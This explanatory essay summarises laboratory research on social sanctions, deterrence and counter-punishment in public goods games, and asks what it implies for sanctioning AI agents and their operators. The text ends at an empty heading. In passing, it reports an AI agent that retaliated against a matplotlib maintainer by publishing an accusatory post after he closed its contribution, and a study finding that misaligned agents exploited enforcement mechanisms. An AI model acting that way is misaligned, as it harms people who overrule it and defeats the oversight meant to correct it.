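# Social sanctions and agents too powerful to punish: what punishment experiments imply for AI

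## What a social sanction is and how experiments measure it

People keep one another to shared rules partly by punishing those who break them, usually without involving police or judges. Flatmates go cold on the one who never cleans, and customers stop using a shop that cheated them. Economists have studied this kind of punishment in the laboratory since at least the early 1990s, in games where volunteers play for real money and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. They now know a fair amount about when it keeps a group cooperating and when it fails. Their results bear on what happens when nobody can punish the rule-breaker, a question that advanced AI makes more pressing. The rule-breaker may be an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking actions with little supervision of each step. It may also be the agent's operator, the person, company or state body that runs the agent or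 supplies the model behind it.

A social sanction is a penalty or mark of disapproval that members of a group impose on someone for what they did. It need not involve money. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strike-breakers and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. Sanctions usually enforce a social norm, which *Social norms and human cooperation* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) defines as a standard of behaviour based on widely shared beliefs about how group members ought to act. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms from conventions, which don't carry the expectation of a sanction, and from moral rules, which people follow out of conviction whatever others do.

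A social sanction, unlike a court's punishment, needs only group members willing to make the effort to impose it. A judge acts for the state, under written law and after a set procedure, and can use force to collect a penalty. Even so, Fehr and Fischbacher argue that legal enforcement cannot function without a broad consensus that the rules are legitimate.

Preventing an act is also different from sanctioning it, because a sanction leaves the choice open and attaches a penalty to the act. A locked door takes the choice away, as does withholding an AI agent's permission to send email. *NormGym* (2026), a test in which a newcomer has to cope with the unstated norms of places such as a café, includes both prevention and sanctions. Walls block the newcomer's path, but it can ignore the norm and still finish its task. An agent that incurs a sanction wears a red X, visible to the others, for one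 time step.

Developers can also adjust the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a low score for bad output changes the model's internal numbers so that such output becomes less likely. People often call the low score a penalty, but it works by changing what the system is disposed to do. A sanction leaves those dispositions as they are. When it works, it does so because the agent notices or foresees the harm and acts differently as a result. The distinction is less clear when a developer trains the next model on records of sanctions.

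### Three ways of being too powerful to punish

A target may be too powerful because the penalty a group can impose is too small to change its behavior. For example, a firm may continue a practice that earns it far more than it loses in boycotts. The experiments can measure with some precision how large the penalty has to be.

The target may also be able to strike back and do the punisher more harm than he or she is willing to bear. Fehr and Fischbacher list the risk of retaliation first among the drawbacks punishers face outside the laboratory. A small case involving an AI agent occurred in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, Shambaugh reported that the agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing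 him of bias and "gatekeeping". Willison (2026) describes how the agent responded to the closure with a link to the post. Closing the contribution drew this public attack even though it was closer to a refusal than to a punishment.

Finally, the group may have no way to penalize the target, however much its members would pay to do so. An agent comes close to this if nobody can identify its operator, or if it returns under a new account after every ban. Experimenters create the pure case by making one player immune to punishment.

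The remedy depends on which of these a group is facing. A bigger fine doesn't help if the target is out of reach, and protecting punishers from revenge doesn't help if the penalty is trivial. An agent and its operator may also be hard to punish for different reasons. A website can ban an agent in seconds with little effect on the company behind it. A boycott can hurt the company, but the agent may have no savings to lose and no reputation that follows it between tasks. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) still tested penalties aimed at agents, in simulated environments, and found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage.

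### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on human sanctions comes from variants of one experiment. In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment and decides, without knowing what the others are deciding, how much to keep and how much to pay into a common pot. Every unit in the pot then pays a fixed return, *m*, to every member of the group, including anyone who paid in nothing. A player's earnings for the round are:

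endowment − own contribution + *m* × (sum of everyone's contributions, one's own included)

The experimenter sets *m* below 1, so that a player gets back less than one unit for each unit they contribute. But *m* times the number of players must exceed 1, so that the group as a whole gets back more than it contributed. Some papers describe the same game as a pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. Doubling the pot for a group of four gives *m* = 0.5.

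Fehr and Gächter used groups of four players, an endowment of 20 and *m* = 0.4. If all four players pay in everything, the pot holds 80 and each player earns 20 − 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 32. If all four keep everything, each earns 20. If one player keeps the whole 20 while the other three pay in theirs, the pot holds 60 and the three contributors earn 24 each. The free rider earns 20 − 0 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, which is 12 more than that player would have earned by contributing everything too.

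Withholding all 20 units gains a player 12 whatever the others do, because each unit withheld keeps 1 and gives up a return of 0.4, a net gain of 0.6. A player who wants only money therefore does best by contributing nothing. Four such players finish with 20 each, although they would have had 32 each if they had all contributed everything.

Real players contribute more than that at first, but most eventually stop. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions started at between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, attribute the decline to the mix of people in a group. Many contribute if they expect others to, but give somewhat less than they expect from the others, and a minority never contributes. Players who expect contributions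 of 80 percent give about 50 percent on average. After seeing this, they expect 50 percent and give roughly 30. In the plain game, players have no better way to respond to a free rider than to stop contributing, which hurts the remaining contributors just as much.

Peer punishment also lets players respond by spending their own money to reduce anyone's earnings, after they see what each of the others contributed. The punishing power is the amount the target loses per unit spent. Many experiments set it at 3, as *The cost of noise* (2022) did for the control group in an online study of 320 people from 41 countries. The penalty can also be non-monetary. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* kept the endowment of 20 and the return of 0.4, and tested monetary and non-monetary punishment in separate conditions with 40 players each.

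### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Later experiments followed the design of a study that Fehr and Gächter ran with 112 students at the University of Zurich in early 1996. They put 40 students into groups of four that stayed the same throughout, and 72 into groups that they reshuffled at random every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in one order and some in the other.

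In this design, the amount a player could take from a target per unit spent on punishment varied. Each punishment point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in the first stage of that round, and points became more expensive as a player assigned more of them to the same target. One point cost 1 unit, five cost 9, and ten cost 30. If the three contributors in the example round above each assign one point to the free rider, they spend 1 unit each and together remove 13.2 of the free rider's 44 units.

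A purely selfish player would not punish free riders. In a group that will never meet again, punishing costs money and brings nothing back. Free riders can work this out, so the threat does not deter them and they contribute nothing. The prediction is the same for fixed groups, even though a free rider punished in round three might contribute more in round four, because everybody knows that round ten is the last. Selfish players will not punish in round ten, so nobody will contribute then. Punishing in round nine therefore has no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If all the players are selfish and know this of each other, contributions should be zero in every condition, whether or not players can punish.

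What the students actually paid in, out of 20, was this:

| Average contribution | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The same people played both conditions, so these very large differences cannot come from one set of students being nicer than another. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped in the first round after they removed it. In one fixed group, all four members contributed nothing in their last round without punishment and everything they had ten rounds later, with punishment.

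Fixed groups did better than changing ones. Their shared history let them settle on a standard, and 82.5 percent of their members contributed the full 20 in the last round with punishment. Contributions in changing groups stayed scattered, and the most common choice, 15, accounted for only 14 percent. The evidence is mostly against the explanation that members of fixed groups were investing in each other's future behaviour. Fehr and Fischbacher report that punishment was only slightly stronger in fixed groups, and the difference was not significant. In the longer working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999) also describe two extra sessions in which no two players ever met twice. Contributions there did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary changing groups.

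Players mainly punished those who contributed less than the others. In fixed groups, a player who contributed 14 to 20 units less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which wiped out about two thirds of that round's earnings. Players close to the average lost little. Punished players in these groups raised their contribution in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 units on average.

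Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment ran for six rounds using only changing groups, with a punishing power of 3. Contributions again held roughly steady, whereas selfish players would have let them collapse. In *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2013) reanalysed data from this experiment, the 2000 study and a third experiment. They found that players typically spent about a quarter of the gap between their own contribution and another player's on punishing that player.

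The third data set, which *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* credits to Fudenberg and Pathak, offers perhaps the clearest evidence that people do not punish as a calculated deterrent. In one condition, the targets learned what punishment had cost them only after the final round, too late to change their behavior, and people punished about as much as before. Anger is a likelier motive. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not taken part to imagine giving 16 in a group where two others gave 14 and 18, then meeting the member who gave 2. Their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but fell to 4 when the others had given only 3 to 7. An imagined meeting is weak evidence about real feelings, but the pattern matches who got punished in the game.

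Punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished, and in the first round groups that could punish earned roughly 40 percent less than groups that could not. When membership was fixed, groups that could punish earned more from the fourth round on and finished about 20 percent ahead. When membership changed, they earned more only in the last two rounds and finished about 10 percent ahead. Ten rounds may be too few to judge the effect on earnings. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note in their review that earnings are often lower when players can punish one another, but tend to rise as cooperation grows and the need to punish shrinks. One experiment with fixed groups and 50 rounds found both cooperation and earnings higher with punishment.

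The Zurich design also gave punishers nearly every advantage. Each player could see every contribution and punish any of the other three. Because each point took a tenth of the target's earnings, no player could become too rich to feel the loss. Punished players saw only the total taken from them, not who had taken it, so a free rider who wanted revenge did not know whom to target. Some seem to have tried to take revenge anyway. A few players who had contributed more than average were also punished, and one explanation Fehr and Gächter draw from a questionnaire given afterwards is blind revenge, in which punished players guessed that high contributors were responsible and retaliated against them in the next round.

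## How much a punishment must cost its target

A free rider in the Zurich game gained 12 units by withholding all 20. The fixed groups punished at a rate that would have taken roughly 29 of the 44 units such a player earned. That fine was more than double the gain, so a player who cared only about money had good reason to start contributing. With a fine of 5 units, the free rider would still have been 7 units ahead.

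### The deterrence condition

Suppose that each point of punishment costs its buyer one unit. The target's fine is then the punishing power multiplied by the points that all the punishers spend between them. If the fine reaches the target only some of the time, the average loss is the fine multiplied by the chance that it arrives. Breaking the rule stops paying once that average loss is at least as large as the gain:

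chance of being punished × punishing power × points spent ≥ gain from breaking the rule

This assumes that the target cares only about money, finds a certain loss of 6 as bad as a 50% chance of losing 12, and can avoid the fine by complying.

When punishment is certain, punishers can cancel a gain of 12 by spending 4 points at power 3 (3 × 4 = 12) or 12 points at power 1. If punishment happens only half the time, they need to spend 8 or 24. With certain punishment at power 1, three contributors who have earned 24 each would have to spend 4 each, leaving them with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed. At power 3 they would spend 4 in total. They spend nothing in a round where the threat alone keeps everyone contributing.

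If the gain rises to 120 and three punishers have 10 points each to spend, they can take away at most 3 × 30 = 90 at power 3. The rule-breaker then keeps a profit of 30 even if punishment is certain, and has an expected profit of 75 if punishment happens half the time. Even with certain punishment, deterrence would take 40 points at power 3, so the group would need a fourth punisher with 10 points or a power of 4. The gain can exceed what a group can take away when an operator runs many copies of an AI agent, since each copy may add to the gain while the people it harms have no more to spend than before.

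People may not punish as severely as they could. In the laboratory, players punish large shortfalls more than small ones. But *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which bystanders did not punish worse violations any harder, whether by confronting the violator or by withholding help. The study also found that worries about retaliation grew with the severity of the violation. If the punishment stays the same while the gain from a violation rises, a large enough violation leaves the violator better off even after being punished.

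### Experiments that vary punishing power

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied only the punishing power. They put 120 people in London into fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with the usual endowment of 20 and return of 0.4. Six groups played without punishment, and six played at each power from 1 to 4.

| Punishing power | Average contribution | Players giving nothing in the last two rounds | Average earnings per round |
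|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 79% | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 40% | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23% | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 2% | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 6% | 28.1 |

Contributions fell over time without punishment and at power 1, held roughly steady at power 2, and rose at powers 3 and 4. All the groups started from similar levels, so the differences arose after people began to punish.

Players at power 1 could have afforded a sufficient fine, and they bought the most punishment, with 230 points in the first five rounds against 163 at power 3 and 70 at power 4. But those 230 points took only 230 units from their targets, while the 163 points at power 3 took 489. People bought fewer points when each one did more damage, though the total damage still grew up to power 3. At power 4 it fell to 280, probably because there was less free riding left to punish.

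The results don't establish power 3 as a general threshold. There were six groups at each level, so chance plays a large part. At power 2, one group contributed 5.3 on average and another contributed 19.3. The threshold must also depend on the gain from contributing less, since a larger gain would take more power or more punishment points to offset.

Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, tested punishment powers as low as one third, meaning that the punisher paid three times what the target lost. No two players met twice. Cooperation lasted only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and costly for the target, which agrees with the London result.

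### When punishment may not arrive

In most of these experiments every punishment takes effect. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, made it a lottery. Sousa first works out a model with two players, one selfish and one who dislikes earning less than the other. The threat of punishment can keep the selfish player contributing only if the probability of enforcement is greater than

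endowment × (1 − return) ÷ (punishing power × points spent)

With an endowment of 20 and a return of 0.4, the numerator of this fraction is the gain of 12, so this is the deterrence condition rearranged. In the model, the other player must also be willing to punish. A player who punishes only to narrow the gap in earnings will never do so at power 1, because both players lose the same amount and the gap stays the same.

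In the experiment, 96 people in Nottingham played ten rounds in fixed groups of four at power 3. After everyone had chosen whom to punish, the experimenters drew a numbered ball from a bingo cage to decide whether the group's punishments would take effect. The probability that they would was 100 percent in one set of groups, 80 percent in another, and 20 percent in the last. When the punishments did not take effect, the punishers paid nothing and the targets never learned that anyone had tried to punish them.

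Average contributions were 13.2 when enforcement was certain, 12.7 when its probability was 80 percent and 6.8 when it was 20 percent. Contributions in the 80 percent groups rose over the ten rounds, much as they did when enforcement was certain, while those in the 20 percent groups started at about 9 and declined.

The deterrence condition accounts for both results. Removing a gain of 12 takes 4 points when enforcement is certain and only 5 when it is 80 percent likely. At 20 percent it takes 20 points, or a fine of 60. Sousa's rules capped the fine at what the target had earned that round, which is 44 for a free rider among three full contributors. A 20 percent chance of losing 44 is an expected loss of 8.8, less than the gain of 12, so the players could not make free riding unprofitable within the round. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a rare but much larger penalty would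 have worked, though it does suggest that a sanction can still be effective if it occasionally fails to be applied.

Players initially punished less when enforcement was weak, even though a failed punishment cost them nothing. In the first round, they assigned each person an average of 2.2 points when enforcement was certain, but only 1.4 and 1.5 in the lottery groups. Later, they assigned more points to people who had escaped punishment before, which Sousa interprets as accumulated anger.

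### Why higher contributions can leave a group poorer

Contributions measure whether people follow the rule, but punishment destroys money, so higher contributions don't always leave the group better off. In a group of four with a return of 0.4 per member, one extra unit in the pot costs the contributor 1 and pays out 1.6, so the group gains 0.6. One punishment point at power 3 costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, so the group loses 4, which cancels the gain from almost seven extra units contributed.

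In the London results, punishment left groups worse off at power 1 and better off at power 3. At power 1, each player contributed about 3.4 units more per round than players without punishment. The extra contributions were worth 2.0 per player, but punishment cost 2.5, a net loss of about half a unit. At power 3, the extra contributions were worth 6.7 and punishment cost 3.4. Earnings also depended on time, because most of the punishment came early. Total earnings exceeded those of groups without punishment from the fourth round at power 4, from the seventh at power 3, and only in the last two rounds at power 2. At power 1, they never did.

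In Egas and Riedl's experiment, earnings were lowest when punishment was powerful enough to sustain cooperation, because the punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. The result probably differs from those in fixed groups because their players kept meeting strangers. In a fixed group, heavy punishment in a few early rounds can sustain cooperation through many later rounds with little further punishment. Among strangers, the benefit of disciplining a free rider goes to people other than the one who paid to do it.

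Punishment must be harsher when players sometimes mistake contributors for non-contributors. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student contributed either all 20 units or none, and keeping them left the student 10 units better off. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 or 6 units from its target, and some groups could not punish. In half of the groups, each contribution had a one-in-ten chance of appearing to the others as no contribution.

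| | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Power 3 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Power 6 | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

In theory, such errors require only a slightly larger fine, about 11 instead of 10. If the group fines everyone whose record shows no contribution, a contributor pays the fine one time in ten and a free rider pays it every time, and only the difference between the two deters free riding. But at power 3 with faulty records, students kept punishing throughout the 50 rounds, and average earnings were lower than in groups that could not punish at all. The paper's statistical tests give conflicting results on whether that loss could be due to chance. At power 6, average earnings were about the same as without punishment.

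The fines that students imposed were smaller than the condition requires. With accurate records and power 3, someone who withheld the 20 units lost about 4 to punishment on average, and someone who contributed lost 0.6, so free riding was still profitable. At power 6 the losses were about 10 and 1.9. Free riding was still slightly profitable, yet students contributed 88 percent of the time. These averages mix thriving groups with groups where everybody had given up, but they suggest that many people contribute even when the fine is too small to force them to.

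### The same question in 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments changes one or two features of the game and fixes the rest. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played for between 1 and 30 rounds. The return on a contribution ranged from 0.06 to 0.7, and the punishing power from 1 to 4. In some games players could chat, reward each other or see what the others had earned, and in some they didn't know when the game would end. The researchers recruited 7,100 people online and recorded 147,618 decisions in 360 conditions, which were paired so that each game was played both with and without punishment. They ran each of the first 320 conditions once to look for patterns, then tested those patterns on 40 new conditions with 8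 to 12 runs each. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in *Science* in April 2026.

Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. To compare earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used a scale called normalized efficiency. A group scores 0 if it earns what it would have with no contributions, and 1 if it earns what it would have with full contributions and no punishment. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

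The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the first wave, the worst-affected cluster of similar games fell from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44 percent, while the best rose from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43 percent. In the second wave, the extremes were a loss of 44 percent and a gain of 29 percent. The extremes of 20 noisy estimates tend to overstate the real ones, and the researchers calculated that only about a third of the variation between estimates reflected true differences between games. Even so, their tests leave little doubt that punishment helps some groups and harms others.

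To find out which features matter, the researchers built a statistical model that uses a game's features and how well groups do without punishment to predict a group's efficiency with it. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. Scrambling whether players could communicate raised the error most, by 60 percent. Scrambling whether the money started in the pot or in the players' own accounts raised it by 18 percent, and scrambling the number of rounds raised it by 11.5 percent. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast the same results, including 53 academics, beat the model.

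Punishing power ranked last, with almost no effect on the model's predictions. This need not contradict the London experiment, because the model predicts earnings rather than contributions. A stronger punishment deters more free riding but also destroys more earnings. There was also less free riding to deter, since these players gave 73 percent of their endowment without any punishment, compared with 23 percent in London. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting matters more than the mechanics of punishment, and they acknowledge that their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave. The London experiment is still the more direct test of how punishing power affects contributions in one particular game, but the larger study is a good reason not to apply London's threshold to other games.

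Communication isn't one of the terms in the deterrence condition, although it may work partly by changing those terms. Players who talk can agree on whom to punish and how much, so that one free rider doesn't get three fines while another gets none. They can also agree on how much everyone should contribute, and some will then contribute that amount without the threat of punishment. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

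### Whether punishment changes the punished

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, object that many experiments do not show that fines change players' minds. Contributions are higher when punishment is possible, and players who have just paid a fine often contribute more in the next round, but they may be responding to what others gave. Someone who gave 5 while the others gave 15 has learned by the end of the round both that free riders get punished and that the others are generous. A person who likes to match what others give would move up from 5 without any punishment. The same doubt applies to the reactions of punished players in Zurich.

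Raihani and Bshary cite two-player experiments in which punishment had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for whether the partner had cooperated. In other studies, punished players cooperated less afterwards, perhaps because they resented the attempt to force them. The published results may also make punishment look more effective than it is, since a meta-analysis covering 18 societies found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

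Randomised designs address part of this objection. Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned people to games with or without punishment, so the higher contributions must come from the option to punish. But players chose whom to punish, so the punishments themselves were not random. They mostly chose low contributors, who had the most room to increase their contributions and saw the most generous examples from others.

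Ambrus and Greiner try to separate the effect of punishment statistically from the effect of the other members' contributions. Students who had withheld their money were more likely to contribute in the next round with each punishment point they received. After controlling for what the other two members had given, this effect was smaller and no longer significant at power 3, but it remained significant at power 6. Students punished despite having contributed became less likely to contribute again at power 3, but this effect largely disappeared at power 6. Ambrus and Greiner advise caution because a student's own contribution, the others' contributions and the punishment are all correlated.

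Sousa's lottery comes closer to a proper test, because a randomly drawn ball decided whether a punishment reached its target. Contributions rose with the number of punishment points a player had actually received in the previous round, even after controlling for the others' contributions. But the analysis pools the lottery groups with groups where enforcement was certain, so the result does not depend only on the random draw. It would be more convincing to compare only players whose punishment went through with players whose punishment failed in the draw.

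Even if the option to punish reforms few free riders, it may raise contributions by reassuring everyone else. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment by Kirchkamp and Mill in which the threat of punishment increased the number of free riders, but total contributions still rose because people who were willing to cooperate if others did gave more. This may be good enough for a group of ordinary people, but reassurance won't influence a member who doesn't care what the others give, whether that is a person, a company or an AI agent. Such a member will contribute only if the fine is large enough.

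## Counter-punishment: when the punished strike back

The deterrence condition includes the cost of a fine to the target but leaves out what the target may do to the punisher afterwards. In the Zurich game, targets could do very little because punishers were anonymous. Outside the laboratory, people often know who criticised or reported them and can retaliate.

Counter-punishment is punishing someone for having punished. If a contributor pays to take 6 units from a free rider, and the free rider then pays to take 6 units from the contributor in return, the free rider has counter-punished. This is also antisocial punishment, which means punishing a player who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Each can occur without the other. A free rider might punish a contributor who has never punished anyone, which is only antisocial punishment, or a contributor might retaliate against a free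 rider who punished her, which is only counter-punishment.

Her response resembles self-defence against an unfair penalty, but it comes too late to prevent the fine and doesn't recover the money. At best, it discourages people from fining contributors in future, which may help the group.

### A third stage for revenge

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested how revenge affects cooperation by adding a stage to Fehr and Gächter's experiment in which punished players could punish back. Sixty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten rounds without punishment and ten with both punishment and revenge. Of these, 36 played in groups that changed every round and 24 in fixed groups. Another 24 students played a control version with punishment but no chance of revenge.

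The first two stages of each round followed the Zurich design, in which each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings. In the third stage, players learned how many points each of the others had assigned to them, and could pay the same prices to assign points to those who had punished them. Players who had received no points could not punish anyone in this stage, so nobody could avoid revenge by waiting until then to punish a free rider. The players' identifying numbers changed every round, which stopped them from targeting a particular person in the next one.

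| Average contribution, out of 20 | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, no punishment | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Changing groups, punishment and revenge | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Changing groups, punishment only (control) | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixed groups, punishment and revenge | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Fixed groups, punishment only (control) | 14.8 | 12.5 |

The averages for punishment with revenge, 5.0 and 3.2, come from the results for each session and group. The working paper prints 3.8 and 2.7, which do not match those results, but the conclusion is the same either way.

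Comparison with the control groups somewhat exaggerates the damage, because those students were more cooperative to begin with. When nobody could punish, they contributed 6.9 units in changing groups and 6.4 in fixed groups. Ordinary punishment therefore added about 3.5 and 8.4 units, while punishment with revenge added 1.4 and 4.8. Over the ten rounds, revenge removed roughly half of the benefit. The trend was worse than the average, because contributions in fixed groups started at about 12 units when revenge was possible, then declined almost as they did without punishment. In the last round, more than half of the members of these groups gave nothing.

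Players retaliated against 25 percent of the punishments in changing groups and 30 percent in fixed groups. When players in fixed groups retaliated, 44 percent returned as many points as they had received and 41 percent returned more.

Even this rate of retaliation makes punishing considerably more expensive. Suppose a contributor who has earned 24 units spends 1 unit on one point against a free rider who has earned 44. The free rider loses 4.4 units. If there is a 30 percent chance that the free rider returns the point, the contributor can expect to lose another 0.7 units, which raises the expected cost of the point to about 1.7. For the punisher, this is like cutting the punishing power by about 40 percent. The threat was probably greater than the rate of retaliation suggests, because the rate leaves out players who expected a harsh response and avoided it by not punishing.

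Players punished less often than in Zurich, even though there were more low contributions to punish. In fixed groups, those who punished used more points each time, 2.2 on average against 1.7 in Zurich, so the main change was that fewer people were willing to punish at all. Only 30 percent of punished players in fixed groups raised their contribution in the next round, compared with 89 percent in Zurich. Nikiforakis suggests that these players saw how reluctant the others were to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

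One fixed group shows how this could happen. Three members contributed everything for most of the ten rounds, while the fourth never gave more than 13. None of the three punished much, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions sharply. In another group, one player spent 77 points on punishing the others without changing their behaviour, and eventually gave less too. The group that did best had four members who started with similar contributions and had little to punish.

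Groups that could punish and take revenge earned less than groups with no punishment in nine of the ten rounds when membership changed, and in six of the ten when it was fixed. *Counter-Punishment, Communication and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto and Solaz, 2016) reports that the journal version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), confirms the pattern. Cooperation was lower with revenge than with ordinary punishment but higher than with no punishment, and earnings were lowest with revenge.

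### Punishing those who fail to punish

Contributors who leave punishment to others are second-order free riders. They benefit from the cooperation that punishment produces without paying to punish or risking revenge. A group could punish them as well, so that staying out of a conflict is no longer the safe choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a "meta-norm" in 1986.

In the third stage of Nikiforakis's game, players could punish only those who had punished them, so they could not punish people who had let low contributors off. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) compared a similar revenge-only game with one in which everyone saw every punishment in the group. Andrighetto and Solaz report that players used the extra stage for revenge, but also to punish people who had let low contributors off. Cooperation still fell overall when counter-punishment was possible.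 Some people will evidently punish those who fail to punish, but in this experiment they did not do it enough to make up for the revenge.

Later evidence for such enforcement is weaker. Kamei and Putterman (*In Broad Daylight*, 2015) looked for it in two versions of the game where players saw all punishments and could respond to any of them. They found no statistical evidence that players punished others for failing to punish free riders.

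### Feuds and long games

A single chance to hit back cannot produce a feud, in which people retaliate against each other repeatedly over a long period. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) therefore let each round continue as long as players kept punishing one another. Andrighetto and Solaz report that feuds were rare over the ten rounds because people avoided starting them. When players kept the same identifying number throughout, so that an opponent could identify them in the next round, they became much less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation and earnings then declined compared with a version in which punishers were safe from retaliation.

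People feud more readily when they disagree about what the rule is. In a 2012 experiment by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, some players gained more from the common pot than others, so it was not obvious how much each should pay in. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment in these groups. A target who believes equal contributions are fair may see a fine for giving only an equal share as an attack.

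If feuds are rare, a longer game might give groups time to settle down. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (*In the long-run we are all dead*, 2012) had 120 students in Melbourne play 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with punishment at power 3. Ten groups could not punish. Ten had one anonymous punishment stage per round, much as in Zurich. In the other ten, members could keep punishing and retaliating within a round, saw exactly who had punished whom, and kept the same identifying numbers from round to round.

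| | Average contribution | Earnings per round, rounds 1–15 | Earnings per round, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous stage | 13.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Unlimited retaliation | 12.6 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

In this experiment, groups kept cooperating despite the threat of revenge, but cooperation hardly raised their earnings. With anonymous punishment, players bought 0.96 punishment points per round in the first half and 0.29 in the second, as the threat of punishment was increasingly enough to sustain cooperation. With unlimited retaliation, the number only fell from 1.05 to 0.80. Engelmann and Nikiforakis attribute most of this spending to two groups that got into long feuds. Each condition had only ten groups, so two feuding groups make a large difference to the average, and the gap in earnings between the two kinds of punishment was not statistically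 significant. The results suggest that most groups can cooperate despite the possibility of revenge, while a few suffer large losses from it.

### Messages and open records

Players in these experiments could fine each other but not explain why. An unexplained fine may look like spite, especially to someone who doesn't know what the others expect. Andrighetto and Solaz tested whether words would help. Their 192 students in Valencia played in fixed groups with permanent identifying numbers. In ten of the thirty rounds, players could punish and then counter-punish at power 3.

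Groups without messages contributed 10.0 units on average in those rounds. In a second set of groups, players could attach a prepared message to a punishment, saying how much one should contribute and why, such as that everyone would be better off. These groups contributed 15.0, but they had also contributed more than most of the others before punishment began. In a third set, players had to write a message to anyone they counter-punished. These groups contributed 15.4, and they had started at about the same level as the groups without messages. Groups with both kinds of message contributed 14.1, so combining them brought no further gain.

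It is less clear that the messages worked by preventing revenge. Players in groups with messages punished about as much as those without, and there was only some indication that they counter-punished less. Earlier sessions in the same laboratory make revenge look even less important. Groups that could punish but had no counter-punishment stage contributed 10.7 without messages and 14.5 with them, almost the same as groups that had the extra stage. In these groups, being able to tell each other what to contribute mattered more than being able to counter-punish.

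What people know about a punishment also affects how they respond to it. Kamei and Putterman had 324 students at Brown University play 15 rounds at power 3, in two ordinary punishment games and six versions that let players react to earlier punishments. In the version closest to Nikiforakis's, players knew only who had punished them in the current round and could punish only those people. Contributions and earnings were lower than in the comparable ordinary game, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). In the most open version, players saw every punishment, could punish anyone for any reason, and were shown how each member had punished in the past. Contributions and earnings were higher than in the ordinary game (p = 0.014). The other four versions made no significant difference.

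This is probably because open records help people tell fair punishments from unfair ones. In the open versions that had a separate stage for further punishment, players hit back between three and fifteen times as hard at someone who had punished a cooperator as at someone who had punished a free rider. When they saw only the punishments they had received, they hit back slightly harder at those who had punished them fairly. These comparisons rest on few cases, and the differences could be due to chance. The success of the most open version also calls for some caution, because it was one of six versions and an otherwise identical version without the display of past behaviour did no better than the ordinary game.

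In the open version without that display, nobody learned who had punished in the last stage of a round, and many players apparently protected themselves from retaliation by waiting until then to punish. In the first punishing stage, groups spent and lost almost four times as much on punishment in the ordinary game as in this version.

### Why people hit back, and why others keep quiet

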